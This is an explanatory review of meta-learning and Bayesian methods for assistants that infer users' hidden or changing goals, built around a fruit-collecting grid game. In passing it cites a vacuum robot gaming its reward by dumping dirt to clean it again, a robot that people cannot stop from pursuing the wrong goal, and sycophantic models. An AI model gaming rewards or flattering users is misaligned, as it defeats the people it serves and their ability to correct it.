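# Meta-learning for assistants that adapt to unknown and changing human intentions

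## What problem is an assistant solving when it is not told the goal?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", means training a machine-learning system on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Researchers have used it to build assistants (robots, game-playing agents and chatbots) that help a user reach a goal without being told what it is. Each goal, or each user, serves as one task. An assistant trained on enough of them should be able to work out a new user's goal from a few observations.

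*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) illustrates the problem with a small computer game. In the version for human players, two players share a five-by-five grid that holds ten pieces of fruit, a mix of lemons and plums. Only one player knows which kind to collect, and the other acts as the assistant. Stepping onto a fruit picks it up. The pair scores +1 for the right kind and −1 for the wrong kind, whoever picked it up, and the round ends after ten moves. The players cannot talk, so the assistant has to rely on what it sees in nearby squares, including its partner's actions there. If lemons and plums are equally likely to be the right kind, an assistant that picks up the nearest fruit scores zero on average, while one that waits for its partner's actions to reveal the right kind uses up moves it could have used to collect fruit.

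### Why the assistant does not know

The informed player in this game has a definite goal but no way to state it. Outside games, people can state their goals but still leave much out, partly because the formal ways of specifying a goal are laborious. One way is to write a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy the goal. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) point out in *Training an Interactive Helper* that writing one for each task is tedious. Demonstrations can also waste effort, because the person giving them cannot see what the machine is uncertain about.

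The informed player might switch from lemons to plums after five moves. The evidence so far would then point to the wrong fruit, and a single step towards a plum could be a change of goal or a slip. *ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces an environment with adjustable non-stationarity (conditions that change over time) to test whether assistants can keep up with hidden goals and changing preferences.

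Users could not state some goals in full even if asked. *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023) gives the example of an online clothes shop whose customers have tastes that are unspoken, shifting and hard to define. People also state goals wrongly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the simulated user is still learning what it likes by trying the options, so asking it would not settle what it wants. An assistant that assumed this user already knew its preferences and only made occasional mistakes could do worse than no assistant.

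### What the experiments measure

Instructions, intentions, preferences and values are easy to confuse. An instruction is what the user says ("get the lemons"). An intention is what the user is currently trying to achieve, whether or not they have said it. A preference is a ranking of options, such as lemons over plums, and may include how much of one the user would trade for the other. A value is a longer-standing standard by which the user would judge their intentions and preferences, such as not wasting food or doing the picking without help.

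The game experiments measure very simple intentions. In the fruit game, the hidden goal is one of two fruits. The anonymous *Preserving Agency* report refers to "values", but its helper lacks only the position of a target square in a small maze. Work on chatbots mostly records preferences, as choices between two responses. Doing well on either kind of test does not show whether an assistant respects a user's values.

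### The assistance game

The usual formal model is the assistance game, in which user and assistant share one reward function that only the user knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. Its parts, with the fruit game as the example, are:

- $S$, the states of the world: where the players and the remaining fruit are.
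- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the assistant (R for "robot"): step in one of four directions, or stay put.
- $T$, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and both actions.
- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters. A reward parameter $\theta$ encodes the goal, here "lemons" or "plums", and only the user observes it.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which both players receive.
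- $P_0(s, \theta)$, the distribution of starting states and goals.
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The user's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on the state and on $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ cannot depend on $\theta$, so it depends on the history of everything the assistant has seen. The best pair of policies maximises the expected total

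$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to deceive because its reward depends on the user's real goal, not on the user's approval. This holds for the game as written, and during training the designer draws $\theta$ and can compute the reward. But nobody can compute the reward when the assistant works with a real person, so it has to rely on what it learned beforehand.

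From the assistant's side this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a problem of choosing actions over time when part of the state is out of sight. The full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the assistant sees only $s$. (In the fruit game it does not see all of $s$ either.) The history matters because each of the user's moves is evidence about $\theta$. If $b(\theta)$ is the prior, the probability that the assistant gives to a goal before a move, then Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after it:

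$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

Suppose that a player who wants lemons would step towards the nearest lemon nine times in ten, and that a player who wants plums would step that way twice in ten. Starting from even odds, one such step raises the probability that the player wants lemons to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. The expected score for picking up a lemon rises from 0 to about 0.64. This calculation needs a prior over goals and a model of how people with each goal behave, and the numbers here are made up. The approaches below differ on where an assistant should get a real prior and model.

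### From hidden goals to a game for two

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant sees the user's actions but not the goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the model in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, with example goals such as cooking a particular dish or finding a folder on a computer. The user picks a goal from a finite list at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end. This amounts to a set of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, all with the same states, and the assistant cannot see which one it is in. Choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for every case. However, the worst cases are unusual ones in which the user's behaviour reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

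Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approached the problem from inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. An assistant shouldn't simply adopt that reward function as its own, because a robot that did so after watching someone make coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the human's reward solves this. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the human acts as if alone, but acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach the robot what the human's reward is.

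Their office-supplies example shows why a person has a reason to teach the robot. The person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. If $\theta = 0.52$, the person very slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, does best by making two, worth 1.04. The robot starts with all values of $\theta$ equally likely and assumes expert behaviour. After seeing two paperclips, its mean estimate of $\theta$ is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, for a joint total of 47.8. If the person had made one of each, at a loss of 0.04, the robot would have made 50 of each, for a joint total of 51.

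Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the assistance game as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the user is a second decision-maker. They proved that this two-player problem reduces to a single POMDP, and that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$. Their model assumes that $\theta$ never changes. The model in *NOPA* (2023), built for household helpers, includes a probability that the goal changes from one step to the next, and this probability can depend on the helper's action.

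Solving these games is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives efficient algorithms with an approximation factor of $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, and proves that achieving a better factor is computationally intractable.

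### Goals as tasks

Fern and colleagues also faced the problem that meta-learning is meant to solve. Designers usually deploy an assistant to users they have never observed, so they don't know how common each goal is or how these users behave. Fern and colleagues started by assuming that the user is close to rational and corrected that estimate as data came in.

Meta-learning gets both from practice. The designer sets up a task distribution, which is the range of goals or users that training examples come from and how often each appears. In an example from *Training an Interactive Helper*, one task for a tidying robot might be where the toys, dishes and clothing go in a particular home. Training then runs in two loops. The inner loop adapts to one task. In that paper, it lasts a single episode, during which the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes as it observes its partner.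 The outer loop then shifts the weights in the direction that would have earned more reward on that task, and moves on to new tasks. Other methods change weights in the inner loop as well.

Many meta-learning methods split each task's data into a support set and a query set. The inner loop adapts to the support set, and the outer loop uses the query set to score how well the adaptation worked. For a chatbot, the support set might be ten choices that a user has made between pairs of responses, and the query set another ten to predict. The fruit game has no formal split, but the partner's early moves serve as a support set and the fruit still to be collected serves as a query set. An assistant that only memorised "lemons" would score badly in this game, because the goal in the next round may be plums.

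### Two other ways to get a goal

The dominant way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward function to many people's judgements and trains the model to score well on it. If 60% of players in the fruit game want lemons and the rest want plums, a lemon is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and a plum −0.2. The best policy then collects lemons for everyone, and four players in ten lose a point with every fruit. A shared reward can take the conversation into account, so a user who types "plums, please" may well get plums, but the averaging still applies to whatever the user leaves unsaid. Laidlaw and colleagues add that scoring single responses discourages the assistant from asking a clarifying question.

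Explicit Bayesian inference avoids the averaging. The designer lists the possible goals, gives each a prior and supplies a model of human behaviour, typically one in which people choose actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the value of the action for the goal and $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick the best action. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the listed goals, which keeps it from putting a likely goal out of reach. The inference went wrong on one puzzle in the test set. The assistant failed there, while a cruder method that drew a goal at random from the posterior sometimes helped.

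A wrong formula for behaviour can even leave a person unable to stop an assistant from pursuing the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. An L-shape allows the person's next block to go either on top or at the side; the other shape requires the side. The person wants the other shape and places the block at the side. The robot assumes that a perfectly rational person would do this with probability 1 for that shape and ½ for the L, so its prior $b$ on the right shape becomes $2b/(1+b)$. With $b = 0.3$ the posterior is 0.46, and the robot finishes the L. Placing the block on top would only confirm the L, so whenever $b$ is below one third, the person has no move that stops the robot from building the wrong shape. For a restricted class of games, Lazarski and Fisac avoid this problem with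 a robot that reads actions as deliberate signals. This is another assumption about people written in by the designer, and they acknowledge earlier doubts about it, but they argue that such a robot responds better to human cues whether or not the assumption is accurate.

There can also be too many possible goals to list. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas their own, about building houses in Minecraft, has more than $10^{400}$. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains the assistant to increase the influence of the human's actions over what happens, without inferring a goal.

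Those who favour meta-learning still want the assistant to infer the goal, but using knowledge it has learned rather than knowledge designers wrote by hand. Woodward and colleagues argue that people understand each other's hints because they share prior knowledge about what the other may want and how the other may communicate it. They propose that an assistant acquire this knowledge by training jointly, on a variety of tasks, with a simulated user who knows the goal. They restrict both agents to physical movements, hoping that the habits the agents form will carry over to a human partner. In *Training an Interactive Helper*, the helper learned, without being given the rule, that its partner standing still beside one kind of object meant the partner wanted the other kind.

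The designer still chooses the task distribution and how the simulated user's behavior is generated. Laidlaw and colleagues consider an accurate model of the human essential, and warn that simulated users produced by reinforcement learning or planning, including those of Woodward and colleagues, can differ considerably from real people. A helper that has learned to interpret such a partner's behavior may misinterpret a person who moves differently.

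## How does training on many goals teach an agent to infer a new one?

The main designs differ in where the inner loop stores what it learns about the current user: in the network's weights, in the network's memory, or in a separate variable that represents the goal.

### A learned starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, put it in the weights. Their method, MAML, looks for starting weights $w$ from which a little ordinary training on a new task goes a long way. For each task $i$, the inner loop takes a gradient step, which is a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It uses the task's support set:

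$$w_i' = w - \alpha \nabla_w L_i(w).$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The outer loop then measures how well the adapted weights do on the query set, and moves the shared start accordingly, with its own step size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w \sum_i L_i(w_i').$$

The outer loop evaluates the adapted parameters $w_i'$ but updates the initial parameters $w$. The best $w$ may therefore suit no user before adaptation, as long as one step from it gives parameters that suit each user.

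Suppose that a model has a single number to set, such as how detailed its answers are, and that it trains on two users whose ideal values are 0 and 4. The loss for a user with ideal value $c$ is the squared distance $(w-c)^2$, and its gradient is $2(w-c)$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, one inner step takes $w$ to $w - 0.5(w-c)$, halfway to the ideal, which cuts the loss to a quarter. The total loss after adaptation is then

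$$\frac{w^2}{4} + \frac{(w-4)^2}{4},$$

which is smallest at $w = 2$. From there, each user starts with a loss of 4, and one step reduces it to 1.

Ordinary training on both users together would also have settled on 2. MAML's starting point differs from that of ordinary training when some users are easier to adapt to than others. Suppose the user at 4 minds errors twice as much, so that the loss is $2(w-4)^2$. One inner step now reaches 4 from any starting point. Ordinary training would move the start towards this user, to about 2.67, and one step of adaptation would then leave the other user with a loss of about 1.78. MAML starts at 0, which already suits the other user, so both losses are zero after one step.

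The model adapts less well to a new user whose ideal value is 10. In the original example, it starts at 2 with a loss of 64, and one step takes it to 6, where the loss is still 16. Further steps would take it to 8 and then 9, but the outer loop optimized the start for a single step and for users between 0 and 4. Goals outside the training range cause more trouble in large networks, where adaptation does not simply move along a line.

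The outer update takes a lot of computation because $w_i'$ depends on $w$ through a gradient, so differentiating $w_i'$ with respect to $w$ involves second derivatives. When Finn and colleagues left these out, the network computation ran about a third faster. Accuracy at recognising images from five classes after one example of each was 48.07% without them, against 48.70% for the full method.

They also tested MAML on sine waves, with a different height and phase for each task. Given a few points, all from one half of the range, the adapted network could still predict the other half, because it had learned in training that every task was a wave. A network given ordinary training on all the waves could not adapt properly from five points. An assistant needs this kind of inference because it has to predict many of a person's choices from the few it has observed.

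The inner step needs a loss, which is a problem for an assistant because somebody has to supply that loss for a new user. In one of the reinforcement learning tests by Finn and colleagues, a simulated point had to travel to a goal whose position it could not observe. At test time the agent made 40 attempts before each update, and the environment scored every attempt by its distance from the goal. With an assistant, a person would have to sit through those 40 attempts, and something would have to score each one against a goal the person never stated. Personalised reward models built on MAML avoid this by using a few of the user's past choices between responses as the support set.

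### Letting the history do the work

An agent can also adapt without changing its weights. A recurrent network takes in the latest observation $x_{t-1}$ and its previous memory state $m_{t-1}$, and produces an output $\pi_t$ (a prediction or a choice of action) and a new memory state:

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f_w(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1}).$$

Anything that the agent learns about the user has to be in $m_t$, which resets at the start of the next episode.

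Woodward and colleagues built their helper this way, using a 2016 method called RL² ("fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning"). The slow learning happens in the outer loop and the fast learning in the inner loop. This kind of fast adaptation takes a lot of practice. In *Training an Interactive Helper*, the environment was a row of five cells with two classes of object, yet training still took a million episodes (10,000 updates of 100 episodes each).

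Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, process the history again at each step instead of compressing it into a running memory state. They can also adapt while their weights stay constant, because their behaviour depends on that history. This is called in-context adaptation. For example, a user who writes "shorter, please" at the start of a conversation changes the later replies without changing the model's weights.

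### Why training leads to Bayesian predictions

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network trained like this should weigh evidence sensibly. The argument is easiest to follow for a network that only predicts a user's next move.

Each training episode begins with a goal $\theta$ drawn from the task distribution $P(\theta)$. A simulated user with that goal then makes a sequence of moves. The network is never given $\theta$. Before each move $x_t$, it uses the moves so far to assign a probability $\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ to every possible move. Its log loss for that step is $-\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is small if it gave the actual move a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

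Now take all the training episodes that open with the same moves $h$. The goals behind them differ, so they continue in different ways. Among these episodes, the move $x$ comes next with frequency

$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, P(x \mid \theta, h).$$

This is the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution: the prediction for each goal, weighted by the posterior probability of that goal. The network's average loss after $h$ is

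$$-\sum_x P(x \mid h)\log \pi(x \mid h) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the next move is, and the network cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$ measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore makes exactly the predictions that Bayes' rule would give, although no step in training computes a posterior. Among sampled episodes that begin the same way, the goals already occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit the frequencies of the next move.

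In the fruit game, suppose that half the players want lemons and that each move is four times likelier under the true goal. A player who wants lemons steps towards a lemon with probability 0.8, and a player who wants plums does so with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 training episodes, the following remain after each step towards a lemon:

| Steps towards a lemon | Episodes with goal "lemons" | Episodes with goal "plums" | Posterior for lemons |
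|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 320 | 20 | 0.94 |

After one such step, another follows in 340 of the 500 remaining episodes, so the network learns to predict a second step with probability 0.68. That prediction is correct only if the predictor assigns lemons a probability of 80%.

The same counting shows how the task distribution acts as the prior. If 900 of the 1,000 players had wanted lemons, then after one step towards a plum, 180 of the remaining episodes would have the goal "lemons" and 80 would have the goal "plums". The network would still assign lemons a probability of 69%. A player who wants plums would have to step towards them twice before the network rated plums as more likely, and this delay would come entirely from the designer's choice of training goals.

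### When the argument holds

The derivation requires that the network have access only to the past and start each episode from the same memory state. The network must be able to represent the Bayesian predictor and have enough memory to keep whatever matters about the past. Training must also reach the lowest loss, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

The new user's goal must also come from the range that the designer sampled. If training left a goal out, the sum over $\theta$ has no term for it, and no amount of evidence can give it any probability. The trained network will still produce an output for such a user, but the theory does not justify trusting that output. Even for a goal within the range, the network's response to a history that did not occur in training depends on how well it generalises, and Ortega and colleagues identify episodes longer than the training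 ones as a particular risk. The goal can change during an episode if goals also switched during training episodes, because the network then learns to allow for switches. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) applies the method to sources that change over time.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 small problems with known best solutions. In ten, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a sequence, such as the flips of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian solutions.

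Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent kept in memory. A Bayesian coin predictor needs only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. The researchers could translate the trained networks' memory states into the Bayesian ones and still get nearly the right outputs. Translating the other way was less accurate, and they suspect that the networks also remembered things they did not need, such as the order of the flips. Coins and slot machines are much simpler than people, and the researchers acknowledge that in harder problems the network may be unable to implement the best policy, or training may not find it.

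The number of training tasks also matters. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) found a way to measure a transformer's prior. They trained one on coin flips, had it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt, and recorded the share of ones in each. The distribution of those shares is the model's prior over the coin's bias. Repeating this from a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros gave the model's posterior. Both distributions closely matched the exact prior and posterior.

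Aswadi and colleagues used this method to confirm two earlier findings about limited sets of tasks. A transformer trained on few tasks treats any new task as one of those few. Above some number of training tasks, it behaves as if a new task could be any in the wider family, even though memorising the training tasks would give a lower loss. At intermediate numbers, it generalises for part of its training and then reverts to the memorised tasks. If the same is true of simulated users, an assistant trained on fifty of them might treat every new person as one of the fifty, and longer training could make this worse.

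No amount of training makes up for missing evidence. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the average squared error of an in-context learner into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and Wakayama and Suzuki's upper bound on it falls as training examples increase. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the evidence, whatever the model. In the fruit game, if lemons count as 1 and plums as 0, two steps towards a lemon leave a variance of $0.94 \times 0.06$, or about 0.06. Only a further observation can reduce it. Wakayama and Suzuki also show that a shift in the inputs between training and use adds a penalty to the Bayes gap proportional to the size of the shift. They prove the bound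 for a simplified transformer that gives every example in its input equal weight, unlike the transformers in chatbots.

### Is in-context learning in large language models Bayesian?

A large language model learns to predict the next word across a wide range of texts, without a list of goals to train on. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that meta-learning can arise without separate tasks, because a long stream of data keeps returning a learner to the same memory state, and the stretches between those returns act as episodes. They added that designers cannot easily control what such a system learns to infer. Others have since described pretraining text as a mixture of hidden concepts, and the model as inferring which concept underlies its prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian account of this kind for large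 models.

The main evidence against the account is that the order of examples matters when it shouldn't. A Bayesian predictor of coin flips gives the same answer however the earlier flips are shuffled, while language models often change theirs. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference, and ask how much the error costs. They gave two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Compared with the Bayesian predictor, the models' extra log loss was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction. (These figures are for the models' predictions with a 1% mixture of equal odds, which keeps any probability from reaching zero.)

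Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, and the difference was largest when there were few examples, as there are when an assistant has a new user. The counting rule gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared, so an assistant that followed it would conclude from one lemon that the player could never want a plum.

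Models do less well when asked to state their beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested them on a game of Twenty Questions about animals and on a made-up science of proteins. The protein science used invented names and randomly generated rules so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. They computed exact posteriors in the simpler protein problems, and when they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

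These results are compatible. Chlon and colleagues measured the probabilities that a model gives to the next symbol in a long, regular sequence, while Filbry and colleagues examined beliefs about hypotheses as evidence came in. Neither group tested whether a model can work out what a person wants, and the evidence on that question is thinner. *Position* (2026) reports that in a Bayesian test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), models often departed systematically from Bayesian updating when researchers manipulated the user's preferences. An assistant can be right to treat a user's opinion about the world as evidence about the world, but only to the extent that Bayes' rule allows.

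*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses a task closer to an assistant's job. A simulated user has hidden weights for a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model recommends flights after seeing the user's earlier choices. The paper compares the model with a Bayesian assistant that updates a probability for each possible set of weights. This comparison is possible only because the researchers designed the simulated user. Nobody knows the right prior for a real traveller, so "Bayesian" can then only mean that a model updates consistently from whatever prior it learned from its training text.

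*Learning Source Structure* (2026) takes the safest reading, which is to compare a trained network with the Bayesian predictor without assuming that they match. It cites earlier work in which capable transformers closely followed Bayesian predictors on the kinds of function they had trained on but diverged from them on other kinds.

### Giving the goal a variable of its own

In an ordinary recurrent network, the guess about the goal is mixed in with everything else in a memory of hundreds of numbers. Latent-variable methods ("latent" means hidden) represent that guess separately. An encoder turns the history $h$ into a probability distribution $q(z \mid h)$ over a short list of numbers $z$, usually by giving a mean and a spread for each number. The policy then chooses actions from the current state and $z$.

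In one common design, the encoder learns $z$ by helping a second network, the decoder, to predict what happens in the episode. Writing $\tau$ for the episode's observations and rewards, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid h)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when $z$ contains the information the decoder needs. The second penalizes moving away from the prior $p(z)$, so the encoder's estimate stays uncertain until the evidence improves the first term by more than it increases the penalty. In the fruit game, $z$ might become a single number that is positive for lemons and negative for plums, with a wide spread before the first move. Training can produce this encoding without anyone specifying what $z$ means. Other designs leave out the decoder and train the encoder on how well the agent performs when given $z$.

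*Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Simulated agents walk through a seven-by-seven grid to one of four goals, and a helper can open a shortcut in a wall for a small penalty. The helper first watches the first four steps of four earlier walks by the same agent. Its network compresses these into two numbers, a single point with no measure of uncertainty, and then decides whether to open the wall. The network was trained only on reward, yet the pairs of numbers clustered by goal.

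A helper that never saw the earlier walks scored −4.82 on average, one that saw them scored −4.66, and one that was told the true goal scored −4.48. First training the helper to predict the agents' next moves raised its score to −4.59. Training it with the correct goals as labels gave the same score, so the labels were unnecessary in this small world. However, the world had only four goals, and the agents always took the shortest route.

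The designer can also fix the meaning of the variable in advance. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the hidden variable is a list of weights for features of a flight, such as carrier and price, and the system updates its posterior over these weights with each thing the user says. This makes the system's guess easy to inspect, but the designer has to know which features matter.

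The distribution that a network learns over its own variable $z$ can have the wrong shape. Encoders often use a bell curve, which has only one peak. If half of all users want the value 0 and half want 4, a bell curve centred on 2 puts its highest probability on a value that nobody wants. Comparing average predictions would not reveal the mistake. In a regression example from Aswadi and colleagues, two posteriors have the same mean and so make the same average prediction, but one predicts a single likely outcome and the other predicts two.

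### Learning a prior over rewards

None of these methods needs to produce a reward function. Keurulainen and colleagues write that their helper developed capabilities similar to inverse reinforcement learning without ever recovering the agents' rewards. They see this as an advantage when the rewards behind human behaviour are too complex to write down.

Meta-inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning struggles with little evidence, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A player who picks up a nearby lemon may want lemons, yellow things or whatever is closest. The meta-learning version trains on demonstrations from many different tasks to learn a prior over rewards, which captures the kinds of reward function people tend to have. If 90 of 100 earlier players chose by kind of fruit and ten by distance, the system can guess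 after one ambiguous pick that a new player is also choosing by kind. If that player then walks past a plum to reach a distant lemon, the system can rule out distance.

Both earlier designs can also infer rewards from demonstrations. With a learned starting point, $w$ is the weights of a network that computes rewards. The inner loop adjusts $w$ until a few demonstrations look sensible under those rewards, and the outer loop checks the adjusted weights against further demonstrations of the same task. With a latent variable, the network computes $R(s, a, z)$, and an encoder infers $z$ from the demonstrations.

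A reward function is useful in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. If someone moves the cupboard, a robot that has learned "dishes go in the cupboard" as a reward can plan a new route. A robot that copied the movements would go to the old place. However, somebody has to give demonstrations, both for training and for each new goal. The method also relies on an assumption about how people act on their rewards, so systematic human mistakes end up in the inferred goal, as they do with hand-written models of behaviour.

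### When a question is worth a move

An assistant that maximises reward over a whole episode can learn to gather information even though it isn't rewarded for doing so. Suppose the helper in the fruit game has five moves left. It can use each move to pick up one fruit of either kind, or it can spend a move asking the player a question, which the player answers truthfully. For simplicity, it gets no other evidence.

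If the helper asks, it has four moves left and knows the goal, so it scores 4. If it collects lemons without asking, it scores $2p - 1$ per fruit on average, where $p$ is the probability that the player wants lemons. At $p = 0.5$, it scores an average of 0 for five fruits. At $p = 0.80$, after one informative step by the player, it averages 3, so asking is still better. At $p = 0.94$, after two steps, it averages 4.4, so it should start collecting. With $n$ moves left, asking is better whenever $n(1-p)$ is more than one half.

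The helper learns this rule in training, so no designer has to write it in. During training, the helper sometimes asks and sometimes does not. Episodes in which it asks at $p = 0.8$ end with a higher total, so the outer loop makes asking more likely in that situation. This result depends on scoring whole episodes. If training had scored each move separately, the question would have earned 0 and the lemon 0.6, and the helper would have learned never to ask. Filbry and colleagues describe expected information gain, the average drop in entropy, as the usual measure of a question's worth in experimental design. At $p = 0.8$ the question gains 0.72 bits however many moves are left, but with only two left the helper does better to collect lemons, so an assistant that maximised information gain would ask too often.

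Training can still miss the rule, because a question is useful only if the helper can use the answer. Early in training it can't, so questions waste moves. Ortega and colleagues deal with this kind of problem by starting with random behaviour and gradually making the policy less random, which leaves time to discover that an action with a poor immediate result can lead to a good one later.

The choice of teacher also affects whether an agent learns to ask about the goal. Ortega and colleagues show that a network can learn to act by imitating experts who know the goal in each training episode. The network behaves like a Thompson sampler, which draws one possible goal at random from its posterior and acts as if that goal were certain. An expert who knows that the player wants lemons never asks, so the network never learns to ask. In the example at $p = 0.8$, it would collect lemons 80% of the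 time and plums 20% of the time, for an average of 1.8 over five moves. A latent-variable agent has the same weakness if its policy receives only one random draw of $z$. If the policy also receives the spread of the distribution over $z$, it can learn to ask when the spread is wide.

Users can learn to provide information in the same way. In *Training an Interactive Helper*, the informed agent lost 0.1 points whenever it moved. During training it first learned to collect objects itself, then to communicate with the helper while both collected, and finally to leave the collecting to the helper. The shared reward was enough to produce this division of labour, although both agents were programs trained together.

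Training a helper to maximize its average score can lead it to risk a bad outcome. With $p = 0.94$ and five moves left, a helper that goes ahead without asking scores 5 in about 16 games out of 17 and −5 in the rest, while one that asks always scores 4. Standard training favors going ahead because it scores 4.4 on average, though many people would rather answer the question. Ortega and colleagues point out that designers can train for caution by changing how often each task comes up, depending on how well the agent does on it. Giving the helper more of the tasks it fails on would push it towards asking.

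## Do assistants trained this way infer goals in games and robot tasks?

The fruit game was the last of four experiments in which Woodward and colleagues trained an assistant together with a simulated user who knew the goal. Neither network received any reward until the episode ended, so the assistant could not infer the goal from the reward. The researchers trained ten pairs for each experiment and, in all but one of the games, tested them on 100 new tasks. Each new task had a new layout of objects, but the goal was always one of the two kinds covered in training.

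### Training with a partner who knows the goal

The first experiment used abstract shapes instead of fruit, on the same five-by-five grid. In one version, the pair lost 0.4 points every time the simulated user moved. These were the average scores:

| | Moving is free | Each move by the user costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
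| With the trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that can see the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a large penalty, the trained assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. The improvement from 1.2 to 3.6 is due in large part to the penalty, which makes working alone not worthwhile. When moving was free, the assistant added only 0.6 points. A fairer measure is the share of the benefit of knowing the goal that the assistant obtained without seeing it, which was about 86% with the penalty and 67% without it.

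Memory was essential. When moving carried no penalty, the assistant without memory moved on 80% of its turns but never picked up an object. It could see where its partner was, but it had no record of what its partner had collected.

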